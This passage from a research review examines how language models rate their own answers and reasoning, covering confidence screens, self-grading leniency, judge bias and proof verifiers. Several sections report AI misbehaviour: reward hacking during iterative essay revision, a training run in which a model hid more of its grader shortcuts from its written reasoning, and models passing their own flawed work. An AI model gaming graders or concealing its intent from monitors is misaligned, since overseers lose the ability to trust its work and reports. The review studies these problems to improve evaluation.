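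### How much carries over from mathematics?

The mathematics results carry over best to factual questions with short answers, where a system can still compare successive answers and measure token probabilities. TASR's rule also worked without significant losses on a model with 550 billion parameters, far larger than most models in the mathematics experiments. The thresholds carry over less well because the same confidence can mean different things before and after a search.

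Token savings measured on mathematics problems are a poor guide to what an agent could save on a long task. A system solving a mathematics problem can discard a trial answer and continue, but an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't undo the action so easily. A half-finished program also has no short answer to compare with the next version.

The earlier principles about the value of another step and the risk of repeated checks also apply to agents. *Bounded Loops* (2026) recommends using a check that the agent can't alter, rather than the agent's own judgement, to decide when a task is complete. For software, this could be a set of tests, though someone still has to measure how often unfinished work passes them.

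## Do self-assigned scores measure the quality of reasoning?

A developer can measure how often unfinished code passes a set of tests. A score with a name like "confidence" or "coherence" is harder to check, because nobody can observe those qualities directly. Psychologists have the same problem with personality traits. They ask whether a questionnaire has *validity*, meaning that it measures the trait it is named after. This property of a score is separate from the validity of a reasoning step.

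There are three common tests of validity:

- *Prediction:* the score should predict an outside standard. Answers with high confidence should be right more often.
- *Agreement:* the score should agree with other measures of the same quality.
- *Difference:* the score should not follow measures of other qualities just as closely.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) illustrates the last two with benchmarks. A model that does well on one set of mathematics problems should also do well on another. But if mathematics scores are just as closely related to scores on geography trivia, the mathematics scores may reflect only a general skill at benchmarks. Something like this happened in an analysis of 591 models that Kearns describes, where scores on different benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.73.

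A self-assigned score can predict whether an answer is right without measuring the quality of the reasoning behind it. This happens, for example, when the score only separates easy questions from hard ones.

### Screening a model's ratings

Personality questionnaires used in clinics and courts include checks for people who give the same response to everything or describe themselves too favourably. If someone fails these checks, the psychologist doesn't interpret the rest of the results. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts this procedure to language models.

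The study used 524 test items and 20 models, from a version of Gemma with 1 billion parameters to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether to bet that it was right. A model failed the screen if it did any of the following:

- kept at least 95% of its wrong answers
- withdrew at least half of its right answers
- withdrew at least half of its answers to items on which nearly all models kept theirs
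- withdrew right answers more often than wrong ones

Four models failed: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the reasoning version of Qwen 80B, and the small Gemma. Two others received a warning.

The table shows withdrawal rates for five of the models, calculated from the published indices. For a keep-or-withdraw choice, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two rates.

| Model | Wrong answers withdrawn | Right answers withdrawn | AUROC | Screen |
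|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.1% | 17.5% | 0.66 | Passed |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.5% | 12.2% | 0.60 | Passed |
| Qwen 80B Instruct | 21.8% | 4.7% | 0.59 | Passed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.1% | 2.2% | 0.55 | Passed |
| Qwen 80B Think | 2.6% | 0.9% | 0.51 | Failed |

The screen is easy to pass. Haiku was the best of the 20 models at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and it still kept half of its errors. Cacioli also ran the screen on artificial response patterns, and one that kept 80% of answers at random passed. The cut-offs also separate some models that behave similarly. The four Gemini models kept between 91% and 97% of their wrong answers, but only one failed.

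Cacioli's main evidence for the screen is that "keep" decisions correlated positively with correctness in the models that passed or received a warning (0.18 on average) and negatively in those that failed (−0.20). This comparison is partly circular, because one of the grounds for failing is withdrawing right answers more often than wrong ones, which guarantees a negative correlation. Three of the four failed models withdrew right answers more often.

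The average for the failed group also depends heavily on DeepSeek-R1, which had a correlation of −0.80, while the other three models had correlations close to zero. R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers and kept most of its wrong ones. A signal that is so consistently backwards is very informative, because a governing module could reverse it. R1 may have misunderstood what "withdraw" meant, or its replies may have been recorded incorrectly, since some of the paper's figures for R1 contradict each other. It would be wise to check the raw replies before concluding anything about R1's judgement.

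Cacioli argues that a model with 94% accuracy and uninformative confidence ratings is more dangerous than one with 88% accuracy whose ratings help identify its errors, because the first gives false assurance. This is reasonable if people rely on the ratings, but the second model isn't necessarily safer. With Haiku's withdrawal rates, the second model would return about 6 wrong answers per 100 questions, as many as the first, and would also withdraw about 15 right ones.

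The results also depended on question format. Some items required the model to choose first whether to answer directly, ask for a hint or decline. Twelve of the 20 models had a different validity profile on these items than on the rest. A developer who wants to use ratings partway through a trace would therefore need to screen them at that point, not only after the final answer.

### What saturated confidence looks like

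Confidence is *saturated* when nearly all the ratings are at the top of the scale. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested for this in seven open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. Cacioli publicly registered the predictions and the analysis beforehand. The models answered 524 trivia questions and gave their confidence in each answer as a percentage.

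All seven models failed the screen. On average, 91.7% of their ratings were 95% or higher, although they answered about 59% to 76% of the questions correctly. Two of them, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, never gave a rating below 50%.

Suppose a model gets 65 of 100 questions right and gives 92 of its answers a confidence of 100%. Even if all eight lower ratings go to wrong answers, the other 27 wrong answers have the same rating as the right ones. The AUROC is then (8 + 27 × 0.5) ÷ 35, or about 0.61. A system that accepted only answers rated 100% would still be wrong 29% of the time, compared with 35% if it accepted everything. Rescaling the ratings can't separate those 27 errors from the right answers.

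The real ratings were similar, with AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.68, so they weren't completely useless. The screen is too strict in treating every rating of 50% or more as "high". A model that gave 99% to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one would fail despite separating them perfectly.

Cacioli also tried a scale of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Accuracy on the trivia questions fell below 5% for five of the seven models, likely because Cacioli prompted the models to classify their confidence in "the answer above" before they had given an answer. The result is therefore weak evidence about such labels in general. Kim and colleagues successfully used a similar scale with 32-billion-parameter reasoning models.

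The seven-out-of-seven failure rate probably doesn't apply to larger models either, since most of the 20 models in the other study passed. Both studies are by the same researcher and use a similar screen, so neither is an independent check on the other. Still, they show that a developer should look at how the ratings are distributed before choosing a threshold. A few hundred questions with known answers are enough to reveal a model that rates everything at 95%.

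### Do different measures of confidence agree?

If stated confidence and token probabilities both measure how sure a model is, they should rise and fall together. In Kim and colleagues' test on AIME competition problems, the correlation between them was only 0.33, so one measure accounts for about 11% of the variation in the other.

Measurement error could explain part of the gap. Random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them, according to a standard formula:

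observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

A measure's *reliability* is its correlation with itself across repeated measurements. If both measures had a reliability of 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.33 would imply a true correlation of 0.55. That would be moderate agreement, but well below the correlation of 1 expected if both measured the same quantity. The estimate is also rough, because the 2024 AIME has only 30 problems and readings taken along one trace are not independent.

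A more basic explanation is that the two scores measure different things. The token probabilities of a trial answer show how much probability the model gives that answer, relative to the alternatives, at that point in its reasoning. A stated rating can also reflect how hard the problem looks, whether the trace contains a check, and which phrases the model learned to use in training. Neither is obviously the true measure of confidence.

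Cacioli tested the small models and found even less agreement. Token probabilities explained about 6% of the variation in stated confidence for the typical model. But most of the ratings were nearly identical, so there was little variation to explain.

In the study of 20 models, those that kept more of their wrong answers also bet on more of them, with a correlation of 0.82. But whether to keep an answer and whether to bet on it are nearly the same question, and each model answered one right after the other. Differences in how readily models approve of their own answers would produce this correlation even if the models could not tell which answers were right.

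Low agreement between two scores can help a stopping rule, since two checks are most useful together when they make different mistakes. But a developer shouldn't substitute one score for the other, or apply a threshold set for one to the other.

### Does a coherence score track logic or style?

A language model can write a smooth explanation of a wrong answer. A researcher can test whether a critic's "coherence" score detects this by varying the logic and the style separately. Here are four solutions to the earlier problem of counting the numbers up to 100 divisible by 3 or 5.

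| Style | Sound logic | Overlap ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Polished | "There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 of 5. Since 6 numbers are in both lists, the total is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47." | "There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 of 5. Putting the two lists together, we therefore obtain a total of 53." |
| Terse | "33 + 20 − 6 = 47" | "33 + 20 = 53" |

A score that measures logic should drop from the second column to the third and stay about the same across the two rows. If the polished answer of 53 scores higher than the terse answer of 47, the critic is mainly scoring style.

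The terse solution might deserve a slightly lower score for coherence, because it doesn't explain the 6. Clear writing and clear logic overlap, so they should correlate somewhat. The researcher has to decide in advance how much difference in style is acceptable.

Existing evidence gives some reason to doubt that self-assigned scores measure the quality of reasoning. The judge described earlier gave almost interchangeable ratings for coherence, internal consistency and utility, so its ratings do not seem to measure three separate qualities. Cao and colleagues also suspect that their models' self-ratings partly reflect length and fluency.

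Length may also affect stated confidence. One of the seven small models in Cacioli's study was a distilled DeepSeek model that wrote a reasoning trace before answering. It gave lower confidence after longer traces, with a correlation of −0.36 after allowing for the difficulty of the question. The model may have written more when it was unsure, in which case its lower confidence would reflect that uncertainty. But if a long trace itself lowers the rating, a rule that stops the model only at high confidence could become less likely to stop it as the trace grows. Testing whether length itself lowers confidence would require comparing traces that contain the same reasoning at different lengths.

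### Judging research proposals

A program can mark answers to mathematics and trivia questions, but the quality of a research idea is usually a matter of expert opinion. An AI system doing research would have to make this judgement often, including when it decides whether to pursue or drop an idea. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that research agents without a reliable filter for ideas risk scaling up flawed methods.

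*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

Even Fable 5's 60% is weak evidence of skill. It got about 55 of the 92 pairs right, while guessing would get 46 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. Almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance.

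Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at judging research proposals, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The small number of pairs makes it hard to compare individual models, but strong general performance doesn't seem to guarantee good judgement on this task.

The human standard has its own weaknesses. Before discussing the proposals, the experts agreed with each other only an estimated 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues raised this to 68% by having them talk through their disagreements and keeping only their strong preferences. Keeping only pairs with a gap of at least two points raised it to 77%. On the 50 pairs that could be compared directly, agreement was 83%. These steps were sensible, because a model can't match a standard that the experts don't share. But they leave only the clearest cases, and experts can agree on a proposal that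 later turns out badly.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and suggested that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to give a considered opinion.

Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs were part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the research question, at least when both proposals answer the same one. A proposal can answer its question well and still be a poor idea, so a quality score that mostly measures relevance would rate some poor ideas too highly.

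TASTE measures how well a model judges work that it didn't just produce. A model scoring its own reasoning has more information about how it reached its conclusions, if it can use it, and more reasons to be biased.

### Do models have access to their own states?

A self-assessment would be especially valuable if it drew on information about the model's internal processing that an outsider can't get from the text. Such access is often called *introspection*. Predicting its own errors isn't enough to show that a model has this access. If a second model predicts those errors equally well from the same question and answer, the first may be using only the text.

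There is some evidence that models can access information about their own confidence. Kumaran and colleagues, cited by Cacioli, studied how the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 produces a stated confidence. They found that the model computes information about its confidence around the time it answers, stores it, and retrieves it when it has to give a rating. This information included more than the token probabilities of the answer. At least in that model, then, the rating is not just invented after the fact.

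The probes described earlier can also predict a model's answer from its hidden states before the text reveals it. A researcher with a probe can read this information, but the model may not be able to put it into words.

The evidence against reliable access concerns this last step. Cacioli also cites Miao and Ungar, who found that a model's hidden states represent calibration and stated confidence in perpendicular directions, which roughly means that one can change without the other. A model could then contain a useful signal of error and still write "95%". This is consistent with the results from Cacioli's seven small models, whose individual ratings were nearly all at the maximum even though their average confidence correlated moderately (0.50) with the difficulty of each question.

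But that correlation has a simpler explanation. Questions about obscure subjects look hard, and a model can learn to give them lower ratings without using information about its own state. A sceptic could go further and argue that "keep", "withdraw" and "95%" are all just outputs that training has made more likely in certain situations.

Cacioli accepts that the ratings are trained outputs but considers the objection irrelevant to whether they are usable, because a rating only has to carry information about which answers are right. This is a good argument when a system is deciding whether to accept answers to familiar types of question. It's less convincing for a stopping rule, which has to distinguish between competing answers, such as 53 and 47, within a single trace. A model that has only learned that counting problems are usually easy for it will rate both highly.

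The available evidence suggests that some models have internal information about their confidence and that their ratings reflect part of it, but can leave much of it out. How much the ratings capture depends on the model and on how the system prompts it for a rating.

### Reasoning that isn't written out

A critic that reads the trace can score only what the model has written. All language models also do some computation between tokens, which the trace doesn't show, and some are designed to do much more of it.

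An ordinary model passes each token through a fixed series of layers. A *recurrent-depth* model runs some of those layers repeatedly before it writes the next token, feeding the result of each pass into the next. It can therefore work longer on a hard problem without writing more text. Such a model might make 4 passes or 40 on the counting question and write only "47" either way.

A critic would then have no steps to score. It couldn't check whether the model had subtracted the overlap or guessed, and a high rating for coherence would apply only to the one line of text. Methods that look for the word "Wait" or for repeated steps would have nothing to detect. Counting tokens would also understate the computation used, because the repeated passes add no text.

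The same problem arises in a milder form if the model writes out some steps but not others. A critic might see a missing step as an incoherent jump even though the model had worked it out internally. The opposite mistake is also possible. If the trace is a tidy justification for an answer the model reached some other way, a critic could correctly judge every written step valid and still learn little about how the model got the answer.

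A system can still decide when to stop without relying on written reasoning steps. It can compare the model's predictions after successive passes and stop once they barely change. It can also measure the probability of the answer or train a probe on the hidden states. These signals require access to the model's internals, and a prediction can settle on a wrong answer as firmly as on a correct one.

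## What happens when the author is the judge, or when the score becomes the target?

A score that predicts correctness well in a test can still mislead in use. A model may be more generous when rating work it has just produced, which can distort even a single rating. If the system uses the score to revise the work or to train the model, the score can also rise over many rounds without the work improving.

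### Leniency towards the model's own work

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software problems and rate how correct the patches were on a 10-point scale. They chose problems that an older open model had failed to solve, so that mistakes would be common. They ran each project's tests to see which patches worked.

The researchers kept the patch the same and changed only where it appeared in the conversation.

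| Where the model finds the patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation, in the user's message | 0.99 |
| In its own earlier turn | 0.92 |
| In the same response as the rating | 0.89 |

Ignoring ties, the model ranks a failing patch above a working one in about 1% of pairs when its AUROC is 0.99, and in about 11% when it is 0.89.

Leniency raised the scores of failing patches the most, which made the scores worse at separating working patches from failing ones. Suppose a working patch scores 8 in a new conversation and a failing one scores 6. If leniency added one point to both, a developer could correct for it by raising the threshold one point. But if it adds half a point to the working patch and three points to the failing one, they score 8.5 and 9, and no threshold can accept the working patch while rejecting the failing one.

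Khullar and colleagues report the 0.99 for the new conversation, but they also report the same figure for Claude Sonnet 4 rating patches that GPT-5 had written. Their plot compares Sonnet 4's ratings with GPT-5's ratings of its own patches, so part of the difference could come from the change of judge. Other comparisons in the paper keep the judge fixed and also show leniency. Ratings rose most when a model's own patch appeared in its earlier turn, and usually rose much less when another model's patch appeared there.

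This makes leniency easy to miss. A developer who tests a critic on stored examples from other models may see almost perfect discrimination, then set a threshold that is too low for the critic's own work. The test has to use work the model has just produced, in the same prompt format as the final system. More reasoning doesn't seem to reduce the leniency, since changing Sonnet 4's reasoning budget had no consistent effect on it in a related rating task.

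The patches were finished work, so the result may not fully apply to a question posed in the middle of a trace. In the earlier tests of DTSR, which prompts a model to judge whether the reasoning is sufficient, the version with the prompt inside the trace stopped later than the version with the prompt in a fresh conversation. Leniency would have made the in-trace version stop sooner, so something else must have contributed to its worse results.

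### Why "you wrote this" has little effect

In a new conversation, Khullar and colleagues also told the model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. The average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on the 10-point scale. This test used a different set of patches, which the models rated for harmfulness, but the ratings of those same patches shifted much more when the patch appeared in the model's own earlier turn.

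This may be because a patch labeled "you wrote this" is still in the user's message, where the model treats it as material to examine. Chat models receive hidden markers that separate the user's text from their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) showed how much these markers matter by placing the same error in either the user's message or the model's own response, then letting the model continue. In the problem of counting multiples of 3 or 5, the planted error would be the answer 53.

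Tsui calls the difference the *self-correction blind spot*:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's text)

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's text but only 28% of the same errors in its own has a blind spot of 65% (1 − 0.28 ÷ 0.80). The average across 14 open models without reasoning traces was 64.5%. In two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Tsui found a pattern of internal activity that depended on whose text contained the error. Shifting that activity towards the "user" side made the models correct more errors, although the text had not changed.

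Reasoning models have a small blind spot, and sometimes a negative one. On school mathematics, a distilled DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters recovered from 92% of the errors planted in its own text and 89% of those planted in the user's. Much of this advantage can come from the word "Wait". When Tsui added it after the error, the average blind spot in the non-reasoning models shrank by 89.3%. With reasoning mode off, the added word raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 12% to 87%, about the same as with reasoning on. Several stopping methods interrupt the model at this word, and CALM prevents the model from writing it. Because the word can lead the model to correct an error, there is good reason to require other evidence that the answer is settled before cutting the reasoning short.

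The 64.5% figure doesn't measure how often models overlook errors in ordinary use, because Tsui planted the errors. Tsui also took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these. Changing the apparent author can't help if the model doesn't know enough to recognize the mistake.

Telling a judge who produced the work may affect its scores more when there is no right answer. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models rate sets of story ideas that models had selected from a fixed list. Describing a set as "your own selection" rather than one by "another language model" raised its average score from about 4.5 to 4.9 on a 7-point scale, no matter which model had made the selection. That is about 7% of the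 scale, compared with 5% or less in Khullar and colleagues' test, so the two results are closer than they first appear. Neither supports relying on labels to control a judge.

### Preferring one's own style

Leniency is different from *self-preference*, in which a judge compares work by several authors and favours its own. Khullar and colleagues presented identical text in every format, so a preference for a particular style can't explain their result. When the texts differ, style may well play a part, but so may quality, since a model that writes the best answers should prefer them.

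Chae and colleagues removed most stylistic differences by using the same prewritten sentences in every selection. When the selections were unlabeled, seven of the ten judges still gave their own higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 showed the largest gap, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. The overall preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

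Judges can also appear biased because they fail to identify the better answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, studied cases where a judge's own answer was worse than a rival's. They compared how likely the judge was to choose its own answer with how likely it was to choose an equally poor answer from a third model, put in its place. They counted only the extra votes for the judge's own answer as self-preference.

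On one set of open-ended requests, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own answer over a better one with an average probability of 39%. It chose another model's worse answer with a probability of about 32%, so self-preference accounted for only about 7 percentage points. Across the experiments that Roytburg and colleagues repeated, the uncertainty that leads a model to choose worse answers even when it didn't write them accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured effect. About half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

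The remainder can still be large, as with Gemma 2 9B, where it was 23 points out of 44. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference on programming tasks even among the texts most predictable to the judge, so familiar wording doesn't fully explain it. The effect was stronger when the judge recognized the work as its own.

Hiding who wrote each answer does little to prevent this. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%. Shared mistakes could explain part of the effect, since a model that gets a medical fact wrong in its answer would then approve the same error as a judge. A system that stopped when that judge approved an answer would return the mistake whether or not favouritism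 caused the approval.

### Revising the work to raise the score

An early study of essay editing, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), showed how a score can drift away from quality when a system keeps trying to raise it. The study started with 23 college application essays written by people. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 played both author and judge. The judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, the author revised it, and the cycle ran five times. Three people scored each version using the same rubric, and none of them saw two versions from the same series.

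With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave similar scores at first. The judge's scores then rose and levelled off, while the human scores stalled and fell in the last round. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving according to both. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores rose in the later rounds.

Pan and colleagues describe this as *reward hacking*, or raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. It happened within a conversation, with no training. A rule to stop at a certain score would have accepted essays because of inflated ratings. Keeping the highest-scoring version would not have solved the problem, because the judge scored late versions higher even though people liked them less.

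The researchers suggest that the author and judge misunderstand the rubric in the same ways because they are the same model. But one of their tests counts against the simplest form of this explanation. A copy of the judge that was given each essay without the earlier conversation produced scores close to the human ones. If the essays had exploited a weakness in the model, they should have inflated the copy's scores too. The conversation probably caused much of the inflation. For example, seeing its suggestions carried out may lead the judge to expect a better essay.

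### Training on the written reasoning

Training can optimize a score much more strongly than five rounds of editing can. In October 2026, for example, Google described a small training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. A shortcut is a way to satisfy the automatic grader without doing the task as intended.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the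 penalty caused the decline. The run did not contribute to any production model, so these rates don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

The 61% figure measures vocabulary, not the number of shortcuts. By the end, the model mentioned 64% of its shortcuts, down from 89%. If the 26% rise in signs of shortcuts means 26% more shortcuts, then every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. A critic that read only the reasoning would have missed that increase and registered an improvement.

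OpenAI had seen the same danger in 2025. *CoT Monitoring* found that a model that read another model's reasoning was much better at detecting shortcuts than one that saw only the other model's actions and outputs. OpenAI also warned, in a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, that training on the reasoning directly can teach a model to hide its intent.

This pressure becomes a risk when a developer uses a trace's scores as training rewards. A reward for coherence might teach a model to write traces that look coherent, although Google's run didn't test that. A governing module that reads the trace only to decide when to stop doesn't create this pressure, because the model learns nothing from the decision.

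### Separating the author from the judge

The simplest remedy for leniency is to ask for the rating in a fresh conversation, as DTSR does. This format gave an AUROC of 0.99 in Khullar and colleagues' experiment, and it requires no second model.

The benefit is less clear when the reviewer has to find specific mistakes. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them in four ways. F1 combines the share of reported problems that were real with the share of planted errors found.

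| Review | Reported problems that were real | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, in the original session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Twice, in the original session | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Fresh session, with the work alone | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

A fresh review was clearly better than a second look in the same session. The fresh review's small lead over a single review in the original session could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Song excluded one of the three single-review runs because most of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that saved them. With that run included, the lead would be statistically significant. In every format, the reviewer missed more than 70% of the planted errors, so a review that finds no problems is a weak reason to stop.

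Sonnet 4's accurate ratings of GPT-5's patches suggest that using a different model as the judge avoids the leniency that comes from rating one's own work. The new judge may still have related biases, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models from their own family and models that behave like them. Roytburg and colleagues' results also suggest that a second model of similar ability would often add little. If most apparent self-preference comes from judges that can't tell which answer is better, an equally uncertain replacement leaves most of the errors in place. The new judge needs to be good at judging problems that the author gets wrong.

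The essay study supports hiding the scoring history from the judge during repeated revision. GPT-3.5's scores stayed close to the human ones when the judge saw only the current essay. The gap also became statistically insignificant when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, even if one of them saw more history than before. But the study used only 23 essays, so it could have missed some inflation. Showing the judge only the current version is the safer choice because that condition directly tests hiding the history.

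Outside checks can supply information the model lacks. Song cites earlier research showing that language models can't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. For code, the check can be a set of tests. For essays or research, people can rate a sample of early and late versions. If the judge's scores are higher for the late versions but the human ratings aren't, further revision is probably raising the score without improving the work.

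Tests can also become a target, since the shortcuts in Google's training run were attempts to satisfy an automatic grader. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping some tests hidden and using them only for the final decision. But if the system reports each failure and lets the model retry until the hidden tests pass, the model can gradually fit its work to those tests too.

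## Can a model be trained to score its own work accurately?

Tests can check code, but not a mathematical proof written in ordinary language, which often has no final answer to compare with a key either. A system that writes proofs therefore has to judge its own argument before it can stop. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a DeepSeek model that learned to do this. Before that training, a model prompted to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate checker easily found flaws. This resembles the leniency described in the previous section.

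### Training a proof checker

Shao and colleagues first trained a critic, which they call a verifier. It reads a problem and a proof, lists any flaws, and gives one of three scores:

- 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous
- 0.5 if the logic is sound overall but the proof has minor errors or leaves out details
- 0 if the proof has a fatal error or a serious gap

On the problem of counting multiples of 3 or 5, a fully justified solution that reaches 47 would score 1. One that subtracts 6 without explaining why might score 0.5, and one that reaches 53 would score 0.

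Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs, and the verifier learned by trial and error to match their scores. Its reward for each proof was 1 minus the gap between its score and the mathematician's.

This reward depends on the score and not on the reasons for it, so a verifier could earn it by correctly giving a flawed proof 0 while inventing the flaw. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports. It judges whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. They multiply the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with invented reasons earns little.

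With this second check, the average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier gave both ratings, and the verifier had been trained to raise them. Some of the gain could come from reports that get higher ratings without being more accurate.

### Rewarding an honest self-score

The researchers then trained a proof writer, starting from a copy of the verifier. It writes a proof, followed by an assessment that uses the same rubric. The verifier grades both parts:

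reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-score × quality of assessment

The accuracy of the self-score is 1 minus its distance from the verifier's score. The table assumes that the written assessment gets full marks for quality.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Self-score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
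| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

A failed proof earns a reward of 0.24 if the model accurately scores it as a failure, and nothing if the model gives it a perfect score. Writing a bad proof on purpose doesn't help the model, because a correct proof earns 0.76 even with the worst possible self-score, which is more than any flawed proof can earn.

However, the formula rewards the model for giving a verdict rather than a probability. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of being perfect and a 40% chance of being worthless. The model does best with a self-score of 1, which has an average accuracy of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a self-score of 0.5 and 0.4 for a self-score of 0. The quality rating gives the model some incentive to look for flaws, but a governing module still shouldn't treat a self-score of 1 as near certainty that the proof is perfect.

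As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. The system generated these by checking each new proof many times and having the meta-verifier confirm any reported flaws. If no check found a real flaw, the proof got a label of 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement. But a proof with an error that the system consistently misses would also get a label of 1, so training could reinforce the verifier's tendency to miss that kind of error.

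### Two stopping rules

DeepSeekMath-V2 scores its own proofs to decide when to stop revising them. The model writes a proof and an assessment of it, then receives both back with instructions to fix the problems it found. It stops when it gives the proof a perfect score or reaches the maximum number of attempts, which was eight in the largest test.

For the hardest problems, the researchers used a much larger search. It starts with 64 proofs per problem and checks each one 64 times, for 4,096 checks. In each round, the system takes the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and selects eight checks of each, preferring those that reported flaws. The model writes a revised proof for each of the 512 pairs of a proof and a check. The search stops when one proof passes all 64 of its checks, or after 16 rounds. The final model both writes and checks the proofs.

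Requiring a proof to pass 64 checks can make up for a weak checker. If each check misses a certain flaw 90% of the time, and the checks are independent, a proof with that flaw has only about a 0.1% chance of passing them all. But if a search produces 512 proofs with such flaws, the chance that at least one passes is about 45%. The checks also aren't fully independent, since the same model performs them all, and a proof whose only flaw is one the model can't recognize would pass every time.

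The rule can also reject sound proofs. If each check wrongly rejects a sound proof 1% of the time, the proof has about a 53% chance of passing all 64. An optimal stopping rule would compare the value of another attempt with the computation it requires, but neither rule does this.

### Who graded the proofs?

Human experts graded some of the results, and the system's own verifier graded the others.

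| Test | Graded by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | Experts | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Experts | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | Experts | 11 of 12 solved; 118 of 120 points |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 olympiad-style problems | Experts | Ahead of Google's DeepThink on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half |
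| 91 in-house problems | Own verifier | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category |
| Olympiad shortlist 2024, 31 problems | Own verifier | Scores rose with more rounds of revision |

The highest human score on the same Putnam contest was 90. The system's contest results came from the large search and are strong evidence that it can produce correct proofs.

The contest results are weaker evidence that the model's self-scores are accurate, because the number of attempts also contributed to them. Shao and colleagues report that every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and that the model usually identified the real flaws in its other proofs. This is encouraging, but only four problems across the three contests were not fully solved, which is too few to estimate how often a flawed proof would pass.

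The results graded by the verifier need more caution. DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained to raise this verifier's scores, while GPT-5 and Gemini were not, so the comparison favours DeepSeekMath-V2. On the shortlist problems, the proofs that DeepSeekMath-V2 rated highest among 32 attempts also received well above average scores from the verifier, so its self-scores agree with the verifier's, but both could be wrong in the same way.

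### Independent tests of proof checkers

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models on 888 university-level proofs written by models. Experts had marked each proof and located its errors. The models had to decide whether each proof was valid and explain why.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
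|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

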